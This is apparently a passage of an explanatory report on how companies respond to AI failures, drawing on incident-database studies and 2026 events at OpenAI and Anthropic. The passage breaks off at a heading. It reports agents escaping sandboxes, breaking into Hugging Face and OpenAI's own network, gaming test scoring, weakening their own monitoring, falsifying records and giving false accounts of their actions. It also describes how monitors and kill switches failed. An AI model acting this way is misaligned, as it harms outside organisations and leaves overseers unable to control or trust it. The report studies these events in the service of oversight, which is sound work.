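The timelines tend to run through six phases, which the researchers call discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Someone discovers the system or the harm it does. Critics then gather evidence and spread the word, and the owner answers them. The owner decides whether to repair the system or abandon it. If the owner abandons it, somebody has to deal with the consequences. The phases can repeat or occur in a different order, and some cases skip one.

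Shortly after the US National Eating Disorders Association dismissed its helpline staff, activists reported on social media that Tessa, a chatbot the association offered to people seeking help, gave harmful advice. When one user described her conversation with Tessa on Instagram, the association's vice president of communications accused her of lying. After an outcry, the vice president withdrew the accusation and the association abandoned the chatbot.

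A system that makes decisions about people usually stays in use longer than one people use themselves. Those it judges, such as a family under suspicion, don't see its output and so can't notice its errors. Pittsburgh experimented with software to predict crime for more than a year before residents learned of it. Oregon had been piloting a tool to predict child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published an investigation. Two weeks later, the state decided to stop using the tool.

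Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems on which other work depended. Tay needed no replacement, but when a court struck down the algorithm that Arkansas used to set hours of home care, officials had to find another way to assess thousands of people. Such dependence is a reason to prepare a fallback. It can also make the most harmful systems the hardest to remove, since an organisation may depend most on the system that makes its most important decisions.

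Most owners that abandoned a system did so by choice, and those that gave a public reason often cited harm. Courts and regulators ended others, but much more slowly. The Arkansas case took three years. Lawyers for people receiving home care in Idaho worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts before they reached a settlement. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

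Publicity made owners of faulty AI systems respond sooner. Some Zoom users noticed that its virtual backgrounds worked worse for people with darker skin, but the company did not reply until one complaint went viral. It then offered a private call to the person who had posted the complaint. Johnson and colleagues found that owners were less likely to fix or abandon a system when they settled complaints in private, where nobody else could hold them to their promises.

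The study favoured cases with plenty of public documents, which were more likely to have attracted attention, so it probably overstates how often publicity works. It also counted a system as abandoned if at least one customer dropped it. By that rule, it counted PredPol, software that predicts where crime will occur, as abandoned, although dozens of US cities had contracts for it. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. Another police-technology company later bought some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software. The share of 24 in 40 is therefore weak evidence of how often harmful systems disappear.

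Abandoning a system also rarely undoes its past decisions. In most cases where an organisation dropped a system after using it, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organisation had reconsidered those decisions. Employers didn't look again at rejected job applications, for example. British exam boards were an exception, withdrawing grades that an algorithm had assigned and replacing them with grades based on teachers' assessments.

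Governments cancel systems for some of the same reasons. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), of the Data Justice Lab, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe had paused or cancelled (Carnegie UK, *New government technologies need more scrutiny*, 2022). They then used documents and interviews to examine cases in fraud detection, policing and child welfare more closely (Civic Tech Field Guide, *Automating Public Services*). According to the lab's summary, which the lawyers Whittaker and Taylor quote, public bodies cancelled systems that failed to achieve their goals, did serious harm, or met strong opposition from communities, journalists or litigants.

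Interviews can uncover motives that newspapers never reported, which gives them an advantage over the public sources Johnson and colleagues used. But a study of cancelled systems alone can't show what causes cancellation, because newspapers may have criticised many other systems just as harshly and governments may have kept them. Johnson and colleagues could compare cancelled systems with 16 that weren't cancelled, but their cases were too few and too selectively chosen to measure the effect of any one factor.

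*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) suggests that harm is a less common reason for abandoning AI systems than the public cases imply. It drew on abandoned systems from an incident repository and cases that practitioners reported in a survey. Many of the systems in the repository had raised concerns about discrimination, toxic content or other harm. The practitioners more often described projects that ended because of limited resources, changes within the organisation or problems in development. Many of these projects had drawn no complaints from outside, and often they had never reached the public.

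The difference is unsurprising given how the cases were found. A database of incidents contains systems that somebody accused of harm, so harm will seem to be the usual reason companies end them. It leaves out weak prototypes that engineers quietly drop, because there is no incident to record.

### How often companies do more than make a statement

Three recent studies have categorized the responses recorded in incident databases, which volunteers and international bodies compile mostly from news reports. Xiao and colleagues examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, an independent collection of controversies involving AI and other automated systems. They read 200 incidents closely to list ten kinds of response, then used a language model to check every incident for each kind.

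The party responsible for the harm made a public statement in 51% of the incidents. These statements included denials and excuses as well as apologies. About 11% of incidents led to changes in the system's design, and about 11% led to the removal of content or the recall of a product. Only 4%, or 47 incidents, led to the lasting discontinuation of a product, feature or dataset. Some responses could overlap in the same incident.

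The language model's judgements about responses matched those of human coders 87% of the time. With that many errors, the exact figure for something as rare as discontinuation is unreliable, but the gap between 51% and 4% is far too wide for the errors to explain. Unannounced repairs are a more serious problem, because a reporter can quote a company's statement on the day of the incident, while the company may repair its software months later without telling anyone. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such changes.

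Some of the 1,060 incidents involved a single wrong answer or a misused image generator, and shutting down the product would have been excessive. The 4% figure for discontinuation therefore doesn't prove that companies keep too many dangerous systems in use. Judging whether it is too low would require knowing how severe each fault was and whether a lesser measure had stopped it.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, used a stricter test, counting only official responses that the company had offered on its own initiative. They analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors have tried since 2023 to mark official responses from the companies involved. The editors had marked 163 news reports or statements, covering 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 met their test. The rest recorded what victims, legislators or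 others had done, or quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist or regulator.

Microsoft's statement on Tay and Google's first statement on Gemini were among the five responses that Richards and colleagues criticize for promising improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently. That criticism is too harsh on Google if one counts Raghavan's longer explanation, which named two causes. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update was much more detailed and included the doubts of its own testers.

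Richards and colleagues also found that companies did not respond more often when it was obvious who was responsible. The developer had deployed the system itself in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a marked response. They tentatively suggest that companies take complaints from other organisations more seriously than complaints from their users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but when a different system harmed an organisation, it opened a formal investigation within a month. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the idea is plausible because an organisation can afford lawyers and may be a business partner.

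The largest of the three studies, *When AI Fails, What Works?*, covers 9,705 news articles about incidents. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract what anyone had done in response, and it found some action in 6,893 of the articles. They then tried to classify these actions using an existing list of safety measures compiled from published frameworks, but about 40% of the labels they assigned were not on that list.

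Popchanovska and colleagues had to add a category for restricting or withdrawing a system, which companies do but the frameworks had barely covered. They also added one for avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility or insists that it has followed the rules. Denial may protect the company from liability, but it doesn't fix the fault. Because the researchers counted articles, one heavily reported scandal could weigh more than a dozen obscure failures. Despite its title, the study shows which measures people took but not which ones worked.

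### What the public record leaves out

All of these studies depend on somebody noticing a failure and a journalist writing about it. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 AI incidents against what the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and found that the companies had reported only 1.7% of them. Companies don't have to report incidents too small to matter to investors, so they weren't necessarily concealing the rest. Still, researchers can't rely on these filings to fill the gaps in the databases, which also over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries.

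Companies repair some AI faults that most people would never hear about. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) examined incidents from the point of view of the engineers who fix them. The engineers resolved 15.2% of the incidents by returning to earlier software or settings, and another 7.6% by adding or disabling a feature. In one case, new software for running models clashed with the code for customising them, so engineers restored the older software for users in certain regions.

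These were largely technical breakdowns, so the percentages don't carry over to chatbots that insult or flatter people. But they show that rollback is an ordinary tool for the engineers who run AI services, though it isn't among Xiao and colleagues' ten kinds of response. The public might not have heard of OpenAI's rollback either if users had not noticed the flattery and the company had reversed the April update on its own. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle.

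Databases of AI failures miss faults that nobody outside the company sees. Some companies repair these faults before anyone complains and others leave them running, so a company's record can make it look worse or better than it is. Nobody knows which is more common. The responses to Tay, Gemini and GPT-4o therefore show that companies act within days when the public can see a fault and is angry about it, but not that they generally act that quickly.

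Needless shutdowns are even harder to find. The databases record harm that AI systems do, so they leave out cases such as a patient losing a useful service because a headline frightened the hospital. The removal of GPT-4o in August 2025 became a public controversy because many people missed it at the same time. If a company withdraws a tool with only a few hundred users, they may have no way to draw attention to the loss, and no researcher will count the decision as a mistake.

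## What did OpenAI and Anthropic do when their agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI admitted this on 21 July. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Both companies paused some of their research while they made repairs, and OpenAI paused again in September after another agent got online.

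None of these agents was working for a customer, so the companies had to stop their own experiments rather than withdraw a faulty product. Stopping without good cause would have lost them time and computing power but taken nothing away from the public, whereas continuing put at risk other organisations that had never agreed to take part in the tests.

### The signs OpenAI missed

The trouble began on 12 May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), when an agent in a training run left a message that other agents could read. In many of these runs, OpenAI had given the agents no internet access and no way to communicate, but they found both over the following weeks. One team at OpenAI noticed this in late May, but the leaders who handled the next warning did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered.

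That warning came on 4 July, when the agents overloaded and disabled a service that supplied them with software. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked one route of attack, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed testing its models' hacking abilities, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

The team had repaired the service but kept the model that was attacking it in use. This mistake is easy to make because an overloaded server looks like an ordinary engineering fault. Someone who also knew what the other team had seen in May could have recognised a pattern, and stopping the tests at that point would only have delayed some results. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several such signs. OpenAI agrees that, in hindsight, it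 should have responded sooner to some of them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a hacking test that included some impossible tasks. Many agents looked for ways to fool the scoring, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face to look for clues. They took control of parts of its systems and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI noticed that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July because the agents had by then attacked OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July it connected the activity to Hugging Face and then notified the company.

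By then the attack had largely ended without anyone stopping it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that it wound down after many of the agents' runs finished on 12 July, but they could not explain why so many finished at once. OpenAI did not detect the activity until a week later.

OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, an internal research model that it had never intended to release. It also paused the use of its frontier models in research jobs that could run code. Some of that work was slowly resuming under new controls by 26 August, while the rest needed further security upgrades. OpenAI's products stayed in service, and the company found no effect on them or on customers' data.

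### The August pause

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI moved staff to security and safety work during the pause.

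The attack was only one reason OpenAI paused the training run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* notes that the company also had early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. The pause was therefore also a precaution against a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Before starting it, the company wanted to study how models behaved in smaller runs, confirm that its safeguards worked and gather more evidence that the models would follow their developers' intentions. It did not say how much evidence would be enough. The run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it restarted on 28 August.

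In the meantime, OpenAI separated risky research jobs from the internet and from one another. It also required automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of its strongest at the time, whenever the model used tools in this kind of training or in tests. Finally, it expanded training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. The first two changes limit what a badly behaved agent can do, while the third is meant to change the behaviour itself.

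### Two reports on the attack

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, published a 91-page analysis. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood counted roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI decided what the outside investigation would cover. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. Their analysis is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI responded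 well.

Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly open. It first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They spent six days on site in total and took no fee, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

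The investigators also had more than a thousand very long records of what agents had done, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read them, and the AI readers often made mistakes. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts, which is a problem for a company that uses such records to decide whether an agent is dangerous.

OpenAI's findings suggest that the attack was preventable. The company monitored models' reasoning during much of its training and in most of its staff's coding agents, but not during these tests. It calculated that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also switched off many of the protections that its customers' systems use. When it repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models'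 tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the attack a textbook case of loss of control and warned that models run without guardrails inside AI companies. OpenAI removed some of them because a test can't measure a model's hacking ability if a filter blocks every attempt. But monitoring can alert staff without interfering with the model, so OpenAI could have measured the same abilities with the monitors on.

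Checking the test itself would also have helped. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI could easily have set them aside until someone had confirmed that they were possible.

### The automatic stop that failed

On 20 September, just over three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* misprints the date as 2 September.) The alarm came after 12 minutes according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), or roughly 15 according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. A staff member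 responded three minutes later.

The training run should have stopped automatically but continued. OpenAI said this led to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours later.

The broken stop left the agent running. It also created a second problem, because people who expect software to end every dangerous run may assume that a run that continues is safe. If this alarm counted as one of the most severe, staff took about five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule allowed.

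OpenAI may have underrated the seriousness of the alarm. Its review found that other agents had reached outside services in a similar way and that its monitoring had not always rated these cases as severely as expected. Mediafax reports that when an agent contacted an outside service but didn't get the information it was looking for, the alert was sometimes read as a failed attempt to get out.

### The September pause

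OpenAI stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It planned to resume after confirming that the gap was closed and trying again to break its own defences. This pause was much broader than the one in August, although OpenAI described the incident as "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. The company took the incident seriously because it was the first since OpenAI had strengthened its security after the Hugging Face attack.

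According to The Tribune, OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when staff stopped the original run. An Associated Press report in Boston 25 News dates the decision to halt development to 25 September, so the wider pause may have lasted only about six days. OpenAI said it had restarted training and internal use, which suggests that customers kept their access throughout.

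OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved. Mediafax reports that the company planned instead to start a new run with additional safety training and testing. It did so even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. Dropping the model was more cautious than repairing the network and continuing training, because a model that has bypassed one restriction despite the penalty may also bypass the next. But if the new run uses the same methods, it could produce a model with the same tendency.

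In the same month, OpenAI cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* reports that the model had shown more deception in internal tests than earlier models. Customers could still use existing models, including GPT‑6 Astra. OpenAI appears to have kept its promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release.

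### Testing the defences

Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had fixed the previously unknown flaws. It barred internet access when it resumed training.

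These tests are a good argument for pausing, because OpenAI found several ways out that it might otherwise have discovered only when an agent used them. The company concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That doesn't rule out routes that take more effort, or routes that an agent could use openly before anyone stopped it, as one did on 20 September.

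OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had reported several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

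Two more cases followed within days of the restart. On 3 and 6 October, agents doing coding work for OpenAI's staff weakened the systems monitoring them, and one gave a false account of what it had done. They ran on models already available to the public. Engadget reports that OpenAI responded by making the monitoring harder to disable and testing whether its models tend to evade it. Neither case appears to have led to another pause. A narrower repair was reasonable because the agents had not broken into anyone else's systems, but an agent that disables monitoring makes its next fault harder to find.

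### What Control Room would change

On 9 November OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can stop research jobs in 35 seconds. Raj reports that OpenAI built it into the servers that run its models because research code changes too often to be a reliable place for it. Customer products do not run through Control Room. OpenAI already had a way to take down the models behind those products, which run on more centralised servers.

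The 35-second delay occurs because the system stores recent permissions to stay fast enough for heavy traffic. OpenAI hopes to reduce the delay to zero, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. But the 35 seconds are counted only from when Control Room receives an instruction to stop. In September, staff spent about two and a half hours unsure whether to stop the run. Control Room should make an automatic stop more reliable, which might have prevented that confusion, but it can't help if the monitoring system rates an alarm too low or nobody orders a stop.

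It also can't undo what an agent has already done. In September, the agent had about 15 minutes online between the first successful message and the first human response. An agent attacking another company could do a lot of damage in that time. Stan also cites experts who doubt that a kill switch is enough for a large model, since copies may run in data centres around the world, some outside the company's control. That objection applies less to Control Room, which covers only research jobs on OpenAI's own servers.

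### Anthropic before its breaches

Anthropic took its first steps before it knew of any break-in. In February 2026 it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had begun to earn rewards without properly doing its tasks. The model wrote notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned and added excessive disclaimers to score well on honesty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before the behavior appeared, and changed the training tasks to prevent the model from learning it again.

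This repair took little effort because Anthropic caught the fault early. It had not detected similar cheating in an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training. The later a company acts, the more work it has to discard, and the more tempted it is to keep a flawed model and patch it.

By spring, Anthropic was creating practice tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt the system behind them and had staff test and repair the tasks they had made. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use and reinstated those tasks only after fixing them. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

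Anthropic began a separate security drive in the same month. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. But during the drive, Anthropic overlooked the testing of its models, especially tests run by outside companies.

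### The breaches and Anthropic's pauses

The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July took place in one of those outside tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but had left it connected by mistake. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking so that the testers could measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that had deliberately given it internet access.

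Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly paused its own. It has not said when the pause on outside tests began or how long it lasted, but both outside and internal tests were running again by 31 August. In the meantime, Anthropic moved its riskiest tests to better isolated systems and built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape before the action takes place, ends the task and alerts a person. If the monitor works, it makes a delay like OpenAI's in September much less likely.

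It also asked outside testers to commit to cutting off internet access by default, checking the isolation before every test, telling the model exactly what it may attack, and confirming that each task is possible. The last precaution is meant to prevent impossible tasks, which led many of OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

Anthropic also paused the riskier practice tasks in its own training for several weeks. Training needed a different version of the monitor, because a model that loses rewards whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid the monitor instead of behaving better. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, while some tasks were still waiting for human review and others for an improved monitor.

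Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed practice tasks to find out whether such tasks could produce agents that attack other systems. In simulations, the model tried to break out and attack other companies' systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The result supports Anthropic's decision to spend a month repairing its tasks. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, because Anthropic's models had broken into real systems only weeks or months earlier, under conditions the simulations may not have captured.

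### What each decision covered

| Decision | What stopped | What kept running | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Mythos Preview training from its latest point | Training from an earlier point | Three days' work discarded | Changed practice tasks |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to practice tasks | Testing and repair of the tasks | About a month | Repaired tasks had to pass a new review |
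| OpenAI, July | Hacking tests, and research jobs in which frontier models could run code | Customer products | Some work still stopped on 26 August | New security controls |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, tests, other research, customer products | Two weeks | Stronger research security and monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | The largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August | More evidence on safeguards and behaviour |
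| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Models with safeguards, for customers | Ended by 31 August | Better isolation, monitoring and rules for testers |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier practice tasks | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | A new monitor, and human review of some tasks |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Apparently customer products | 11 days by OpenAI's count | The gap closed and further attempts to break out |
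| OpenAI, September | Training of the model that got online | Plans for a new run | For good | None |
| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT‑6.1 Astra | Models already on the market | Cancelled | None announced |

### Were the pauses enough?

The companies say in their defence that they stopped the dangerous work, repaired what had failed and then carried on. Their customers' systems had protections that the tests lacked, so withdrawing ChatGPT or Claude would have hurt millions of people without stopping the agents responsible. OpenAI reported that the pauses caused significant costs and delays to its research, and Anthropic diverted engineers from new products. Anthropic described pacing within a company as repeatedly choosing safety over speed when the two conflict.

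Some evidence suggests that the repairs helped. In July, OpenAI's first alarm came eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In September, the alarm took about 15 minutes, and the agent did far less. A longer pause in August might have uncovered the network gap, but OpenAI could never have been sure of finding every gap before restarting.

Critics doubt that such repairs are enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* reports that the model for long tasks that OpenAI took offline earlier in 2026 had repeatedly escaped its sandbox. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for pausing that model at all. But he argues that monitoring a model that keeps trying to escape is no lasting solution, and that a company that patches one symptom after another is "sitting on a time bomb". In OpenAI's September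 incident, the agent bypassed the restrictions even though its training penalised doing so, which supports his argument.

OpenAI can fairly be criticized for acting only after harm in July, because its staff had seen warning signs since May. The criticism applies less to the two companies' actions during the rest of the year. Anthropic discarded training in February and froze its tasks in April without waiting for a disaster, and OpenAI cancelled GPT‑6.1 Astra before its release. Anthropic's early work still did not prevent its breaches, because it had focused on its own systems and paid too little attention to outside tests.

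The more serious weakness is that each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI announced the October restart only after it had happened. METR and Redwood had been able to investigate the agents, but the August terms did not let them assess the repairs. Their six days on site in the summer were spread over more than two weeks, so a similar outside check of the repairs in September would probably have lengthened the pause. That delay would have been modest compared with the risk of restarting on a mistaken assumption, as OpenAI had done in early July.

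## Why would a company keep a dangerous system running?

A company with good rules and working controls can still keep a dangerous system running, because it bears all the losses from stopping the system but only part of the harm from an accident.

Suppose that withdrawing an AI system for ten days to repair it would cost the company $35 million. Keeping it in service for those ten days would carry a 5% chance of $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million. This is more than the cost of withdrawing the system, so on these figures the company should withdraw it.

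But much of the harm would fall on other people. If the company would bear 30% of it, its own expected loss is $15 million, which is less than the $35 million cost of stopping, so it keeps the system running. It would stop only if it bore more than 70% of the $50 million expected harm. More generally, a company that looks only at its own costs stops when *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *s* is its share of the harm, *p* the probability of harm, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of stopping.

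The formula also gives the level of risk at which the company would stop. With a 30% share, it stops only if it puts the chance of harm above about 12%. If it counted everyone's losses, it would stop above 3.5%. A manager who honestly puts the risk at 8% would therefore keep the system running, even though the public would be better off without it.

### Lost revenue

The largest companies have much more revenue at stake. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $16.96 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), or roughly $184 million a day. Ten days without any sales would cost it about $1.8 billion. The loss would probably be smaller, since Anthropic could withdraw one model and keep selling the others, but it could be larger if customers left permanently.

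Most of a company's costs continue while its product is off the market. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and adjusted operating income, a measure of potential profitability, of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Ten days of revenue at that rate would be about $900 million, more than half of that income. Anthropic also has about $900 billion of commitments for computing power and data centres, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype but Fails to Revive AI Trade*. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to keep growing quickly to afford these commitments.

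OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their products during the pauses of 2026, so those pauses are poor evidence of what either company would do if the system that earned most of its money became dangerous.

### Rivals who do not stop

Competition can turn a short interruption into a lasting loss. The business publication Inc. Russia points out that a developer that delays a release may lose customers and its technical lead if competitors keep releasing stronger models. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI was seeking money at the time, so it had a reason to make the launch sound successful. But if it was right, each month a new model is delayed gives rivals time to win those customers. OpenAI has also complained that its September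 pause hurt it competitively.

This pressure was visible well before 2026. *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*, a CNBC article published by NBC Los Angeles, draws on interviews with more than a dozen AI professionals. Employees described tightening deadlines and a feeling that they must not fall behind. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged AI staff in a memo to "turbocharge" their work and stop "building nanny products". Some interviewees had seen the change while working at the companies, but others had something to gain from the story, such as an executive whose firm sells safety audits. The article also cites OpenAI's release of a GPT-4o update that flattered users, but OpenAI blames that release on misplaced trust in favourable test results, a mistake it could have made without any rival.

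A company with rivals can also argue that stopping alone protects nobody if its customers move to an equally dangerous system. This argument was behind Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. It fails if the rival's system is safe, because customers who switch are then safer. A company that uses this argument should therefore have to show that its rival's system is at least as dangerous as its own.

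Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a better reason to keep developing strong models in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He argues that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure infrastructure and defend against rogue agents, though he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument supports keeping good defensive systems available, but it supports running a system that has started attacking people only if nothing else can do the defensive work.

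### Customers and staff who depend on the system

The protests over GPT-4o showed how strongly customers can object to losing a system they rely on. A company's own staff can come to depend on one too. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they put in themselves. A day of machine work may be worth less than a researcher's day, but withdrawing the models that do this work would slow OpenAI's research sharply, and the people deciding whether to withdraw them would lose their own tools.

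Shutting down a system would also take tools away from safety staff. OpenAI uses AI to investigate suspicious activity, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to read the records. If the suspect model also does the monitoring, shutting it down could leave staff less able to find out what went wrong. An older model could take over part of the work, but the gap between it and the current model grows with each new release. A company that delays the decision for a few months may therefore find a shutdown harder than it would have been at first.

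### Investors

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83 each in a public offering worth about $81 billion, the largest on record, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

At that valuation, a 1% fall in the share price erases $15 billion, about eight times what Anthropic would lose in ten days without sales. Executives may therefore worry more about how investors will react to a withdrawal than about the lost sales. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, The Paypers reports, and many employees hold shares too. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes. The pledge weakens their personal motive to protect the share price, although a higher price would also mean more money for the causes they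 support.

Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares. Observer notes that these shares generally carry no votes, but that several of the buyers could also profit if Anthropic's growth increases demand for their chips and cloud services. The buyers can't vote down a pause, but they may dislike one because it could lower the value of their shares and, for several of them, reduce sales. Anthropic also needs some of them for computing power.

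Shareholders have some reason to want caution, because a disaster would hurt them too. But they cannot lose more than they paid for their shares, however much harm the company does to other people. They get the full benefit when a risk succeeds and bear only part of the harm when it fails. Anthropic warned investors by listing existential risks to humanity in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. Investors who bought shares after reading that warning have less reason to complain if Anthropic later loses sales by being careful.

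It is too early to say how investors respond to caution. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 for the first time in premarket trading on the day Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were too dangerous to release. *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, an IBTimes UK article, mentions both events without linking them. Technology shares had been falling since early October, so the timing may be a coincidence.

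Some employees told Axios that they feared executives would put profit before safety. Anthropic answered that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that the company has done so at least once, when it delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Delaying an unreleased model is easier to explain to shareholders than withdrawing one that customers pay for.

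Anthropic's offering also put pressure on OpenAI, which hopes to list its own shares as early as 2027. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid a long, public shutdown beforehand.

### Doubt about the evidence

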